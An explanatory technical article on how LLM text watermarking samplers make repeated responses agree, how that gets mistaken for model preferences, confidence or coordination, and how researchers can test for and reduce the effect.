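| Only this word has a 1 | 1/4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.595 |
| Only the alternative has a 1 | 1/4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.595 |

The average agreement is about 0.538. Averaged over keys, each model still writes the word as often as before, but the two now tend to write it on the same occasions.

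Agreement between the models moves towards 0.80 as layers are added. Each layer changes both models' probabilities in the same way, so the first model's probability for the word stays above the second's. Once the choice is almost settled, both models write the word under 40% of keys, both write the alternative under another 40%, and they differ under the remaining 20%. After 30 layers, agreement is at least about 0.70. Two models that disagree about which word is likelier would therefore write the same one most of the time.

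The same arithmetic applies to one model answering two different questions that lead into the same funnel, as in the quiz example.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether Claude models share a key, though it says that another company's AI would have a different one. Desyatirikov's outside audit provides some indirect evidence. In September 2026 he asked three Claude models to write out a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. He used nine numbers that differed only in the last digit. In Fable 5.1, which already had a watermark, the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. In Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic then listed as unmarked, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

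This result alone doesn't establish that the watermark was the cause. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so the outcome was inconclusive under the audit's preset rule. An unwatermarked Qwen model showed a shift as large as Fable's.

By 8 November, Anthropic listed both of the other models as watermarked, and Desyatirikov tested them again. One now showed a shift of the same size, with the same pattern across the digits and no refusals. He concludes that this favours a keyed watermark as the explanation, but considers the question unresolved. A shared key would explain the matching pattern, because separate keys would tend to favour different fruits after different digits, but this is only one match in one artificial task.

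## What the sameness is mistaken for

Desyatirikov suspected a watermark because he was auditing one. Someone who asked Fable 5.1 the same question many times, with the same number each time, might instead have reported that the model has a favourite fruit. Changing the number's last digit could have changed that report.

For Gemini and Claude, the misreadings below are predictions based on how the watermark works and on experiments with open models, since no published case appears to show anyone making them about either model. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the watermark for habits that come from training.

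### Agreement and confidence

People often estimate how sure a model is of an answer by asking the same question several times and counting the matches. This works when the answers are independent. If a model gives one answer a probability of 99%, ten independent answers all match about 90% of the time. If it is evenly split between two answers, all ten match once in 512 times. The sure model is about 460 times as likely to give ten matching answers as the undecided one.

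Now suppose the answer is a single token and all ten draws use the same g-values in a 30-layer tournament. Extending the earlier calculation from two draws to ten gives the undecided model at least a 57% chance of producing ten matching answers. Even if the sure model always produced ten matches, it would be less than twice as likely to do so as the undecided model, so ten matches are no longer strong evidence of confidence.

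This misreading has the strongest evidence of those discussed here. Guo and colleagues measured it on open models with Gumbel-max sampling and found that the vote share on short trivia questions no longer predicted which answers were correct.

Even when answers are independent, their agreement shows only how likely the model is to give that answer, and a model can be very likely to give a false one.

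### Favourite names and words

Suppose a model chooses a heroine's name from ten equally likely names, one of them "Elara". If every story introduces her with the same four tokens, such as "a young woman named", the key gives each name the same g-values every time. With about one key in ten, "Elara" becomes the usual name, and with most other keys it hardly appears. In either case, a reader would mistake the key's effect for the model's own preference, although the model gives all ten names the same probability.

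If 100 stories instead introduce the heroine in 100 different contexts, each context has its own g-values. Averaged over keys, each story then has an independent 10% chance of naming her Elara. The number of Elaras follows the same distribution as without a watermark, with an average of 10 and almost always fewer than 20. A name that dominates across many unrelated contexts must therefore have a high probability in the model itself.

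A Gemini user's complaint illustrates the difference. In *Gemini cannot come up with unique name for characters*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user describes an app that had written over a hundred stories with Gemini. By the user's rough estimate, "Elara" and "Lyra" turned up 90% of the time. The user gave the app a list of names to avoid, and Gemini came up with variants such as "Lyraella". Katje, in *Who the frack is Elara?*, reports the same name in song lyrics and asks why Gemini "loves her so much". (Both posters had built a story-writing app, so they may be the same person.)

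Both posters used Google's AI Studio, and a correction in another thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, confirms that text from AI Studio and the Gemini API is watermarked. But a watermark can't make one name dominate a hundred stories with different plots. At most, it could have added to the repetition where several stories used the same stock phrase before a name. A reply to the first complaint suggested training data as the cause.

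Hamilton and Mimno (2026) provide better evidence that the name comes from the models. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, they collected 20,000 stories from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They sent each model five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. "Elara" appeared in 13.1% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elias" in 26.5%, while 51.2% had a lighthouse. They accessed the models in April 2026, months before Anthropic or OpenAI announced a text watermark.

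In that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A watermark could exaggerate or hide this habit, because a title comes at the start of a response, where a sampler may use the same pseudorandom values every time. With the same model weights, the title might appear on nearly every story under one key and on almost none under another. A survey that used only the second key would miss the model's preference for that title.

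Models also have strong preferences in choices that seem arbitrary. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) asked 42 models from 22 providers to choose between two ordinary words, using 30 pairs in both orders, with and without a sentence of context. Without context, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time and "smooth" over "rough" 88.3% of the time. Separate watermarking keys would favour "sweet" at some providers and "bitter" at others, so they can't explain a preference shared across so many providers. Word frequency also explains little, since the models preferred the more common word in only 19 of the 30 pairs.

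The models also chose whichever word came first 67.5% of the time. A watermark can't cause that across many pairs, because g-values belong to tokens, not to positions in a list. Context mattered even more, as a sentence about black coffee raised the share for "bitter" from 10.1% to 99.8%. A small change in wording can change the model's own probabilities, so a different answer after such a change is not by itself a sign of a watermark.

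Google's models scored highest of any provider's for choosing the same word when the order changed. Watermarking may have affected this score, because Alonso used the models through an API that watermarks its text. If Google's sampler starts every response with the same placeholders, as vLLM's does, the key would favour the same word in both orders and could raise the score. If it uses the end of the prompt instead, the context differs between the two orders, and the watermark would tend to make the choice less consistent.

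The audit repeated each question only ten times per condition. If a model is equally likely to choose either option, ten independent answers give a 95% margin of error of about ±31 percentage points. The audit gives 15 points, which is roughly one standard error. The margin would be even wider if the answers were coupled, so a single model's apparent preference within one pair is weak evidence.

A watermark is also very unlikely to make a model often use a word it would otherwise almost never use. Anthropic gives the example of "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast". If Claude gives it a probability of one in a million in some context, at most two keys in a million can raise that to 50% or more, by the same argument as for the wrong word in the Newton example. Top_k and top_p would normally remove such a word anyway.

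Stock phrases often lead people to blame the watermark wrongly. Readers have joked that Claude's real watermark is its overuse of "load-bearing" and "genuine". Anthropic acknowledges that AI models overuse "quietly" and the construction "this isn't X, it's Y", but says looking for such patterns is fundamentally different from checking for a watermark. These phrases recur after many different words, so they come from the model's probabilities.

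### Narrow output and training

When a model produces only a small part of the variety it could, researchers call this mode collapse and usually attribute it to training, often with good reason. But similar outputs from one prompt don't prove that the model learned a narrow distribution.

Guo and colleagues compared the wording of ten responses to the same request. For each pair, they took all the four-token sequences that occurred in either response and calculated the share that occurred in both. Across 26 test combinations, this share averaged 19% with ordinary sampling and 73% with Gumbel-max sampling under a fixed key, even though the models' weights were the same.

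Such a test doesn't show what the model would write under another key. Raising the temperature doesn't show this either, because the shared pseudorandom values still narrow the choice of tokens.

Even so, there is strong evidence that much of the narrowness comes from the models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and described 25 of them in detail. They generated 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, then scored how similar the responses were using sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers.

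In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they mostly answered different requests, so they only give a sense of the scale. A sampling method designed to increase variety left 61.2% of response pairs above 0.8. Much of the repetition was of ideas expressed in different words. A watermark acts on particular tokens in particular contexts, so it can't directly make responses express the same idea in different words.

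To find the source of the lighthouse stories, Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute. The name "Elara" was almost absent from a collection of 2,700 recent novels. It occurred 108 times per million words in the stories used for post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and produce preferred answers, and 1,221 times per million in the generated stories.

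Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words most typical of generated stories. The share was 3.0% in the first stage of post-training, where the model imitates example answers, and rose to 8.0% and 10.9% in two later stages based on preferences and rewards. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment training gives a few stories disproportionate influence, perhaps because many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters. They haven't tested that explanation, so the evidence points to post-training but doesn't establish how it would make the stories alike.

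Comparisons over time are especially easy to misread because Anthropic has added watermarks to models already in use, including Haiku 4.5. Someone who repeated the lighthouse test today and found less variety than in April might conclude that Anthropic had retrained the model, when the sampler alone could have caused the drop.

### Copies and related models that agree

Suppose you ask two copies of a model, with no contact between them, to pick one of two equally likely code words. Without watermarking, they match half the time. If they are watermarked with a 30-layer tournament and share the same key and context, they match at least 90% of the time. An observer might conclude that the copies had reasoned about each other to coordinate, when they had only used the same pseudorandom values.

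A match rate above 50% doesn't prove there is a watermark. Copies of a model have the same weights, so even when they sample independently, they usually produce the same word if it is much more likely than the rest. Related models may match for a similar reason, as they are often trained on much the same data.

The watermark also can't pass a message from one copy to another. The g-values depend only on the key and the tokens, and neither copy can use them to learn what the other was told. If one copy's choice tracks a fact that only the other received, something other than the watermark must explain it, such as a shared file.

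For models from different companies, separate keys rule out coupling as an explanation. Suppose one model gives answer a with probability P(a) and the other with probability Q(a). If the keys are independent and both watermarks are non-distortionary, the average chance that both give a is

E[Pₖ(a) × Qⱼ(a)] = P(a) × Q(a),

where k and j are the two companies' keys. This is the same as without watermarks. A particular pair of keys can produce extra matches on one question, but not consistently across many questions.

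The similarity between different companies' models reported in *Artificial Hivemind* must therefore have another cause. Jiang and colleagues found that responses from different models were, on average, 71% to 82% similar. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 81%, and when asked to describe a phone case, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Responses from all 25 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time" formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

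The study doesn't establish the cause, but it suggests shared data sources or training data that contains text from other models. The separate-key argument doesn't rule out a watermark for every match, because two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page, and models from one company could share a key. But nothing in the study indicates that a watermark caused that match, and matches between companies are common enough to show that identical phrases can occur without one.

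### When one choice spreads through a conversation

Within a conversation, a watermark can indirectly make a word recur in many contexts. If the key leads a model to name a heroine Mara in chapter one, she will still be Mara in chapter twelve, because the earlier chapters are in the model's context and it gives "Mara" a high probability. Two hundred uses of the name in one novel are therefore evidence of a single choice, and anyone testing whether the model prefers a name should count separate conversations rather than occurrences.

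Another model can also pick up a watermarked model's wording. In *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking*, Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues (2025) had unwatermarked models converse with models watermarked by either Gumbel-max sampling or a green list. They used small Guanco models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and set the detector to a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

| Text from the unwatermarked model | Flagged, Gumbel-max partner | Flagged, green-list partner |
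|---|---|---|
| One reply | 3.2–3.9% | 4.6–7.6% |
| Five replies combined | 6.0–8.4% | 10.2–18.2% |

The unwatermarked models had copied short sequences from their partners, and the detector counts a copied sequence as evidence of the watermark no matter which model wrote it. When Khachaturov and colleagues masked sequences that had appeared in the input, the signal disappeared. Anyone who concluded from a positive result that both models were sampling with the same key would have been wrong.

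The effect mostly disappeared when GPT-4o replaced the small model. With a four-token setting, the detector flagged 1.1% of GPT-4o's combined replies to a Gumbel-max partner and 1.8% of those to a green-list partner. The experiment didn't include tournament sampling, but copied text would carry high g-values in the same way.

### When the watermark enters the weights

A model trained on watermarked text can learn the watermark's biases. If the key makes "overcast" unusually common after "today was cold and", the new model may learn to prefer "overcast" there, and it will keep that preference with an ordinary sampler and no key. The preference then comes from the new model rather than its sampler, although the watermarking sampler originally caused it.

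Whether this happens depends heavily on the length of the seeding context. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 to generate 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs, then trained Llama-7B on them. They tested million-token samples of Llama's own output for the watermark.

With SynthID-Text, the trained model clearly inherited the watermark when the g-values depended on zero or one preceding token. With two or three, the detector found no watermark, even in a million tokens. The green-list watermark was still detectable with two preceding tokens but not with three. The published version of SynthID-Text uses four preceding tokens, so a model trained in a similar way on its output should inherit even less of the watermark.

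Common phrases are the most likely exception. Pan and colleagues found that the more often a context appeared in the training data, the more strongly the new model inherited the preferences that followed it, with almost no inheritance for rare contexts. Training on a much larger dataset produced with one key could therefore give a model a few fixed preferences after very common phrases, while an overall test still found no watermark.

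One suggestion is that models from different companies sound alike because they have learned from one another's text. With four tokens of context, the watermark's pattern would probably contribute little to this similarity. A habit of writing about lighthouse keepers could spread much more easily, because a model can learn it from stories that share no four-token phrase.

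## Testing whether the sampler is the cause

A provider can look up the g-values behind a suspicious word or switch the watermark off. An outside researcher usually has only the responses, so they have to change one thing at a time to see what makes the responses more or less alike. This can work because the watermark depends only on the key and the last few tokens, while a preference in the model's weights can depend on anything in the prompt.

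### Record the conditions

Before running any tests, testers should record the exact model name, the date, the platform, the temperature, top_p and top_k, any fixed random seed, and what the provider said about watermarking at the time. They should save whole responses, not just the extracted answers, because they will need the tokens that came before each choice. They should also count refusals, because different refusal rates across versions of a question can distort the comparison.

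The date matters because, as Desyatirikov notes, Anthropic has added watermarks to older models without saying when it began watermarking each one. The platform also matters, since Anthropic lists its own products separately from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

Anthropic warns that six older models may not carry the watermark reliably at unusual sampler settings. Researchers cannot rely on those settings to turn the watermark off, because it may still be there. Changing the temperature also changes how often responses agree, whether or not the watermark is present.

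### Compare with an unwatermarked run

The most informative comparison uses the same weights with and without a watermark, which you can do with an open model on your own server. Guo and colleagues explain that a vLLM server set up for watermarking watermarks every request unless the request opts out. You can send one prompt many times, opt out a random half of the requests, and compare how much the outputs agree within each half. The test needs several keys, because a single key can lower agreement by chance. If agreement is consistently higher with the watermark, the sampler is causing the difference, at least in that model.

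For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is a set of responses from before the watermark, such as the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from Haiku 4.5 in April 2026. However, the provider may have changed something else in the meantime, which limits this comparison.

### Change the words just before the choice

One way to test whether the sampler is the cause is to keep the question the same and change only the lead-in, the few words the model writes immediately before the choice. Each new lead-in gives the candidate words new g-values, so the favoured word should change with the lead-in if the watermark is the cause, and stay the same if the model has a general preference.

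The test needs more than one new lead-in, because if two words are equally likely, the watermark has a 50% chance of favouring the same word again. With eight lead-ins, the chance that it favours the same word every time is only 1 in 128. The words should also be about equally likely before watermarking, because a watermark seldom overrides a large difference in probability.

The lead-in has to be in the response, since the published sampler takes its context from there. But quoting it in the prompt for the model to copy may switch the watermark off, because some samplers could count the prompt as text already seen and apply repeated context masking to anything copied from it. It is safer to have the model compose the lead-in from a description or a scrambled version.

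### Keep those words and change the rest

The next test is to keep the lead-in and change the earlier part of the prompt, such as the setting of a story. A watermark should keep favouring the same word as long as the model's probabilities stay similar. The lead-in has to be at least as long as the seeding context, or that context will include changed words. Claude's seeding context length is unknown, so a longer lead-in is safer.

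Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer trivia questions ten times each under a fixed Gumbel-max key, adding a different random string to each prompt. All ten short answers were still identical for 81% of questions, compared with 36% for ordinary sampling without the added strings.

A model's general preference for a word would persist in a new setting, just as a watermark's effect would, so changing the setting is a useful test only when combined with different lead-ins. A favoured word that changes with the lead-in but not with the setting indicates a watermark.

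### Compare frequencies with probabilities

With an open model, you can calculate each candidate's probability at the point of choice, under the temperature, top_k and top_p you sampled with. Ordinary sampling should pick candidates at about these rates after every lead-in. A watermarked sampler should depart from them after individual lead-ins but come close when averaged over many.

Some providers return token probabilities with their responses. A tester needs to know whether the provider calculates them before or after applying the watermark, because probabilities calculated afterward would match the observed frequencies and hide the watermark's effect.

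### What each cause predicts

| Cause of the agreement | New lead-in | Same lead-in, new setting | Frequencies against the model's probabilities | Same model without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark with a reused key | Favoured word often changes | Favoured word stays | Differ after each lead-in, match on average | Agreement falls |
| General preference | Favoured word stays | Favoured word stays | Match | Agreement stays |
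| Lead-in changes the meaning | Favoured word may change | Favoured word may stay | Match | Agreement stays |
| Preference tied to the setting | Favoured word stays | Favoured word changes | Match | Agreement stays |
| Low temperature | Changes only if the model ranks the words differently | Changes only if the model ranks the words differently | Match after adjusting for temperature | Agreement stays |
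| Stored responses | New response, then exact copies | New response, then exact copies | Do not match | Copies continue until storage is off |

To rule out stored responses, you can put a different random string at the start of each prompt, far from the choice, as Desyatirikov did in his tests of Claude. Stored responses differ from prompt caching, in which a provider reuses the model's computations on a prompt but still draws each word afresh.

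A lead-in that changes the meaning is the hardest cause to rule out, because it can produce the same pattern as a watermark in both the lead-in and setting tests. Telling them apart requires the model's probabilities or an unwatermarked run.

### An example with invented counts

Suppose a researcher notices that a model always names its heroine "Mara". The researcher asks for a story set by the sea or in a city, allows only the names "Mara" and "Nell", and collects 20 responses for each of eight lead-ins. The counts below are invented.

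| Lead-in | "Mara" in 20 sea stories | "Mara" in 20 city stories |
|---|---|---|
| and her name was | 20 | 19 |
| they all called her | 1 | 0 |
| a woman known as | 19 | 20 |
| she introduced herself as | 17 | 18 |
| everyone knew her as | 0 | 1 |
| people there called her | 3 | 2 |
| she signed herself as | 19 | 19 |
| the letter was signed | 1 | 1 |

Across all eight lead-ins, each name appears in exactly half of the 320 stories, so there is no sign of a general preference. The first lead-in alone would have suggested a strong preference for "Mara". The setting makes almost no difference.

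The same four lead-ins favour "Mara" in both settings. If each setting had four such lead-ins but the settings were unrelated, the two sets would match only once in 70 times. Something about the lead-in therefore determines the name, but the effect could come from either the watermark or how the model itself processes the words.

Suppose the researcher calculates the model's probabilities and finds that "Mara" has between 45% and 55% after every lead-in. Even at 55%, an ordinary sampler would write "Mara" 20 times out of 20 in only about one of every 156,000 sets of 20, so the sampler is the likely cause. If the model instead gave "Mara" 97% after "and her name was" and 4% after "they all called her", those probabilities would explain the counts without a watermark.

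Some audits discard a question when the model nearly always gives the same answer, since a choice that doesn't vary usually reveals little. That rule could discard evidence of the sampler's effect here. With 30 layers and one key, you would expect a nearly fixed choice after each lead-in, even when the model assigns both names equal probability.

### Correct the sample size

Coupled responses carry less information about the model's preferences than their number suggests. Suppose you have ten responses, and any two of them share randomness at the decisive step half the time. By the variance formula given earlier, they are worth

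10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8

independent responses. If half of them choose "Mara", the 95% margin of error widens from ±31 percentage points to ±73, which rules out nothing.

Collecting more responses under the same conditions hardly helps. A hundred responses are equivalent to 100 / 50.5 ≈ 1.98 independent ones, and collecting more can't raise that number above two.

These figures are for Gumbel-max sampling. Under a 30-layer tournament, the correlation for an even choice is at least 0.80. If responses share g-values half the time, the correlation is at least 0.40, and ten responses are worth at most 10 / 4.6 ≈ 2.2 independent ones.

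You can estimate the correction by running an open model with and without a watermark and measuring how much the watermark raises agreement between responses. If two responses agree 40% of the time without it and 70% with it, the value for the formula is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. This value should be an average over several keys, and it may not apply to another model or prompt.

In the "Mara" example, the 40 responses to each lead-in share g-values across both settings. With a correlation of 0.80, each set of 40 gives about as much information as 1.24 independent responses, so all 320 give about as much as ten. The overall share of 50% therefore has a margin of error of about ±31 points, compared with ±5 for 320 independent responses. Repeating a lead-in helps test whether the watermark is the cause, but using 320 different lead-ins once each is a much better way to measure the model's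 general preference.

### A published black-box test

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, combined changes of context and setting in a formal test. It needs no key, no token probabilities and no control over the sampler. They designed it for green-list watermarks, and it works as follows:

1. Ask the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits.
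2. Use ten different verbs and nine different digits, which gives 90 combinations, and collect 100 responses to each.
3. Take the fruit the model chooses most often overall, and calculate the log-odds of that choice in each combination.
4. Compare the combinations that share a verb, and flag those where the fruit is unusually common or unusually rare.
5. For each digit, count how many verbs have a flag in the same direction. The test score is the highest of these counts minus the lowest.
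6. Shuffle the 90 values 10,000 times and record how often the shuffled values give a score at least as high.

The repeated digits act as the lead-in, and the verb is the more distant context. If one digit favours plums after almost every verb and another disfavours them, the score is high. The share of shuffles that score at least as high gives the p-value, the chance of a score that high without a watermark. To be cautious, the researchers used the upper end of a confidence interval for that share. The test cost less than $3 at OpenAI's prices in November 2024.

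The test also works on tournament sampling, which shifts probabilities according to the recent context much as a green list does. On Gemma 7B with SynthID-Text, the median p-value over 100 runs was 0.000 to three decimal places. The number of repeated digits had to equal the length of the seeding context. With a four-token context and five 3s, the tokens "3333" occur once before the last digit and again before the fruit, so repeated context masking switches the watermark off at the fruit, where the test measures it.

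The test for green-list watermarks still worked when the sampler picked one of three keys at random for each response. The median p-value stayed below 0.0001 for every model tested. The test also worked when the provider switched the watermark off for every second request.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried a simpler check, counting duplicates. They asked for 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of" and compared the first 50 tokens. An ordinary sampler should produce almost no exact duplicates, while a sampler that chooses among 256 fixed sequences of random numbers can produce at most 256 different texts. Duplicates alone don't prove a watermark, because some models write very similar openings anyway, so the researchers had to compare 75 tokens for Claude 3.

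In late 2024, researchers ran the context test on the Gemini 1.5 Flash API and found no evidence of SynthID-Text. This was consistent with Google DeepMind's statement at the time that it used the watermark in Gemini's website and app. They did not test the website because they would have had to collect thousands of responses by hand. Google now watermarks the API's text, so the result applies to an earlier version of the service. Their tests of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro also found no evidence of a watermark, but those results are just as old.

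### Why the test can miss a watermark, or invent one

Desyatirikov applied the context test to Fable 5.1 in September 2026. None of his first ten configurations detected a watermark, although Anthropic said the model had one. One possible reason is that the test asks the model to copy digits from the prompt, and a sampler can be set to leave copied text unwatermarked. He showed this effect on Qwen2.5-3B, where he controlled the watermark. With the standard SynthID-Text code, the test score was 9. When he made the sampler treat the prompt as text already seen, the score fell to 1, the same as with no watermark, even though the sampler was still watermarking other text. A provider might do this to avoid marking passages that a user supplied and the model copied.

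The test can also miss a very weak watermark. With one tournament layer, it detected the watermark in 7% of trials with 100 responses per combination and 13% with 1,000. With two layers, it detected the watermark in every trial with ten responses per combination. Collecting more responses doesn't solve the problem because the threshold for flagging a watermark depends on how much the model's choices vary between verbs, and extra sampling doesn't reduce that variation.

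Desyatirikov's attempts to avoid copying caused false positives. When he asked for "twelve copies of digit 3" instead of showing the number, naming the digit changed which fruits the unwatermarked Qwen model preferred. To compare a repeated context with a new one, he then asked for two lines with either the same number or different numbers. This design passed its checks on Qwen, but on Claude it gave a positive result for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked. The instruction had affected the answers before any context could repeat. For instance, Fable chose bananas on the first line in 42% of responses when told to repeat the number and in 13% when told to change it.

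The 40-digit test that found the large shift in Fable shows the model a number with spaces and asks it to write the number without them, so that it doesn't just copy the text. But with the same wording, the unwatermarked Qwen3-8B showed a range of 59 percentage points, compared with only 10 when it copied the number. A large shift therefore isn't enough to identify a watermark, and neither is a comparison with a different model.

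The best evidence came from testing the same model twice with identical prompts. Sonnet 5's range rose from 12 points to 47 in the November retest. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, both watermarked from launch, had ranges of 48 and 39 points, and all three models favoured digits in a pattern similar to Fable's. Haiku 4.5 remained an exception, with a range of only 13 points after Anthropic had listed it.

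If a watermark caused these patterns, Anthropic can't be using a new independent key for every request, because that would average out the effects. A small pool of keys would still fit the results. Coupled responses from Claude are therefore a realistic possibility, though the experiment doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

### What separate keys reveal to outsiders

If each customer has a separate key, different customers' responses should favour different words in the same contexts. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested whether an outsider could learn these differences. They simulated 16 accounts using Qwen2.5-14B with the same prompts, each with its own green-list key. They then trained a text classifier on responses labelled by account and used it to predict which account had produced each new response.

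The classifier was right 11.3% of the time with 100 training responses per account and 73.0% of the time with 4,000, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed close to guessing when the accounts shared a key or had no watermark, so the classifier had learned the effects of the keys. Someone comparing two accounts could mistake these effects for differences in the model's personality or in the users' prompts.

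The classifier's errors would matter if someone used it to unmask an account. In a test on one target account, it recognised all 100 of the target's responses but also wrongly attributed 48 (3.2%) of 1,500 other responses to the target. If only one response in 1,000 came from the target, the classifier would produce about 32 false matches for each correct one.

When Aremu and colleagues tested whether outsiders could identify text, they used only a green-list watermark with a one-token context. Such short contexts recur so often that their effects are unusually easy to learn. The researchers expect watermarks that preserve the model's distribution to reveal less, but they have not tested this.

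A researcher could investigate whether a provider uses the same key across accounts by running identical lead-ins from several accounts and checking whether the favoured words match. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test can distinguish a shared key from separate ones, but the green-list results suggest that this comparison could at least provide evidence. Neither Aremu and colleagues nor Desyatirikov reports trying it on a commercial model.

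## Keeping responses independent while still marking them

A provider can stop the responses to a request from reusing the same pseudorandom values, which makes the responses fully independent but weakens detection. It can also add randomness that the key doesn't control, but the responses then remain partly dependent on each other.

### One list of used contexts for the whole request

K-sequence masking extends repeated context masking to all K responses to a request by having them share one list of used contexts. The first response to reach a context gets the watermark there. When another response reaches the same context, the sampler draws from the model's distribution with ordinary randomness.

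This makes the watermark K-sequence non-distortionary. Averaged over keys, the K responses have the same joint probability as K ordinary samples, because no set of g-values affects more than one choice in the request. Guo and colleagues credit the method to Hu and colleagues (2024). *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* gives the same guarantee for tournaments with two candidates per match, so a provider could adopt the method without replacing the tournament. DeepMind kept the one-response setting because stronger guarantees can reduce detectability and require more computation. Anthropic's announcement of Claude's watermark doesn't mention any setting for independence between responses.

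Detection is weaker because answers to the same question share many phrases. When Qwen2.5-7B answered GSM8K maths problems in JSON, only 53% of the positions the detector scored carried the watermark. The detector has access to only one of the ten responses, so it can't identify which positions to leave out. If all positions were equally informative, it would need 1/0.53² ≈ 3.6 times as much text. The real loss is probably smaller, because shared phrases tend to be predictable and would carry little signal even if marked.

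### A different key for each response

The provider can instead keep ten keys and give each response its own. Two responses then get unrelated g-values even when they reach the same context. Up to ten responses are fully independent, and a response no longer loses its watermark when it shares a phrase with another.

The detector doesn't know which key the sampler used, so it has to try all ten, and each attempt is another chance for unmarked text to score highly by luck. If the detector allowed a 1% false positive rate for each key, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of unmarked texts. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the rate a for each key must satisfy

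(1 − a)¹⁰ = 0.99,

which gives a ≈ 0.1%. By chance, one unmarked text in 100 scores at least 2.33 standard errors above the average, and about one in 1,000 scores at least 3.09. The threshold therefore rises from 2.33 to 3.09. Since the signal grows with the square root of the length, a text that would just reach the old threshold needs (3.09/2.33)² ≈ 1.8 times as many tokens to reach the new one.

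Trying ten keys also takes ten times as long, though Guo and colleagues measured only 15 milliseconds for a 250-token response.

Drawing a key at random for each response is simpler, because the sampler doesn't have to track which keys it has used. But some responses will share a key. With 16 keys, any two responses have a 1 in 16 chance of sharing one, and among ten responses there is a 97% chance that at least two do.

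### Two keys chosen at random

Meta's TextSeal chooses between its two keys afresh at every token. It uses the second key with probability α, which Sander and colleagues set to 0.1 by default. Two responses in the same context use the same pseudorandom values if both draw the first key or both draw the second. The probability of that is

κ = (1 − α)² + α².

At the default setting, κ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so 82% of the coupling remains. With two keys, at least half of the coupling always remains, for the same reason that two tosses of a coin match at least half the time, however biased the coin is. The minimum, κ = 0.5, occurs when the two keys are equally likely.

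The detector scores each token under both keys and adds the scores, weighting them by how often the sampler uses each key. This avoids separate tests, but the unused key contributes only noise. The formulas in Sander and colleagues' paper imply that the detector needs 1/κ times as much text as with one key, which is 1.2 times as much at the default setting and twice as much when the keys are equally likely. At a 1% false positive rate, ten separate keys therefore need less extra text than two equally likely keys, and they remove all of the coupling within a request instead of half.

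TextSeal's detector has only two keys to check. The two keys also suit speculative sampling, since the small model's drafts can use one and the large model's corrections the other. Sander and colleagues chose the two-key design after comparing four ways to restore variety. Skipping the watermark at random, at a rate adjusted for entropy, did about as well.

Their comparison measured how much the wording of two answers overlapped, which can fall a lot while the final answers stay coupled. In Guo and colleagues' test on trivia questions in JSON, the default setting reduced the share of questions with ten identical responses from 99% to 12%. With this setting, two whole responses match only if the random choices of key rarely change the output. Yet the majority answer was right 53.7% of the time, no better than the 54.4% with one key and well below the 59.3% without a watermark.

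### Softened Gumbel sampling

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept a single key in *GumbelSoft* and made the final choice of token random. Gumbel-max sampling can add noise, −ln(−ln u), to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. GumbelSoft divides these totals by a temperature τ, turns them into probabilities, and draws a token. The closer τ is to zero, the more the method behaves like Gumbel-max sampling.

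Fu and colleagues compared GumbelSoft with skipping the watermark at random and with shifting the list of pseudorandom values by a random number of places. When they set each method to produce highly varied output, GumbelSoft was the easiest to detect. Even when its extra draw picks a different token than Gumbel-max sampling would, that token tends to have a high score.

But GumbelSoft doesn't preserve the model's probabilities, even for a single token averaged over all keys. The extra draw flattens the distribution, making unlikely tokens more likely. In the Newton example, setting τ to 0.5 raises the average probability of the wrong word from 1% to 1.5%.

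Some coupling also remains because responses in the same context still get the same noise. On trivia questions, Guo and colleagues measured agreement inflation of 14% with τ at 0.5 and 31% with τ at 0.3, compared with 85% for Gumbel-max sampling under a fixed key.

### SOLO

Guo and colleagues designed SOLO to reduce the number of positions that a shared list leaves unmarked. SOLO keeps the list but makes the contexts more specific, so two responses seldom share one. Its seeding context consists of the last two tokens and two "anchors" from earlier in the response, one from the tokens 3 to 12 places back and the other from those 13 to 32 places back. Two solutions that both contain "the total cost is" will usually have different anchors, so both can carry the watermark after that phrase.

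SOLO hashes every token in each range and uses the one with the lowest hash as the anchor. This makes the watermark more resistant to editing than using a token at a fixed distance. If the anchor were always the token 20 places back, inserting one word would change the anchor for each of the next 20 positions. With SOLO, the token with the lowest hash usually stays the same when its neighbours shift by one place. In Guo and colleagues' tests, an inserted or deleted token spoiled an average of 5.9 positions with SOLO, 27.0 with anchors at fixed distances, and 4.4 with an ordinary four-token context.

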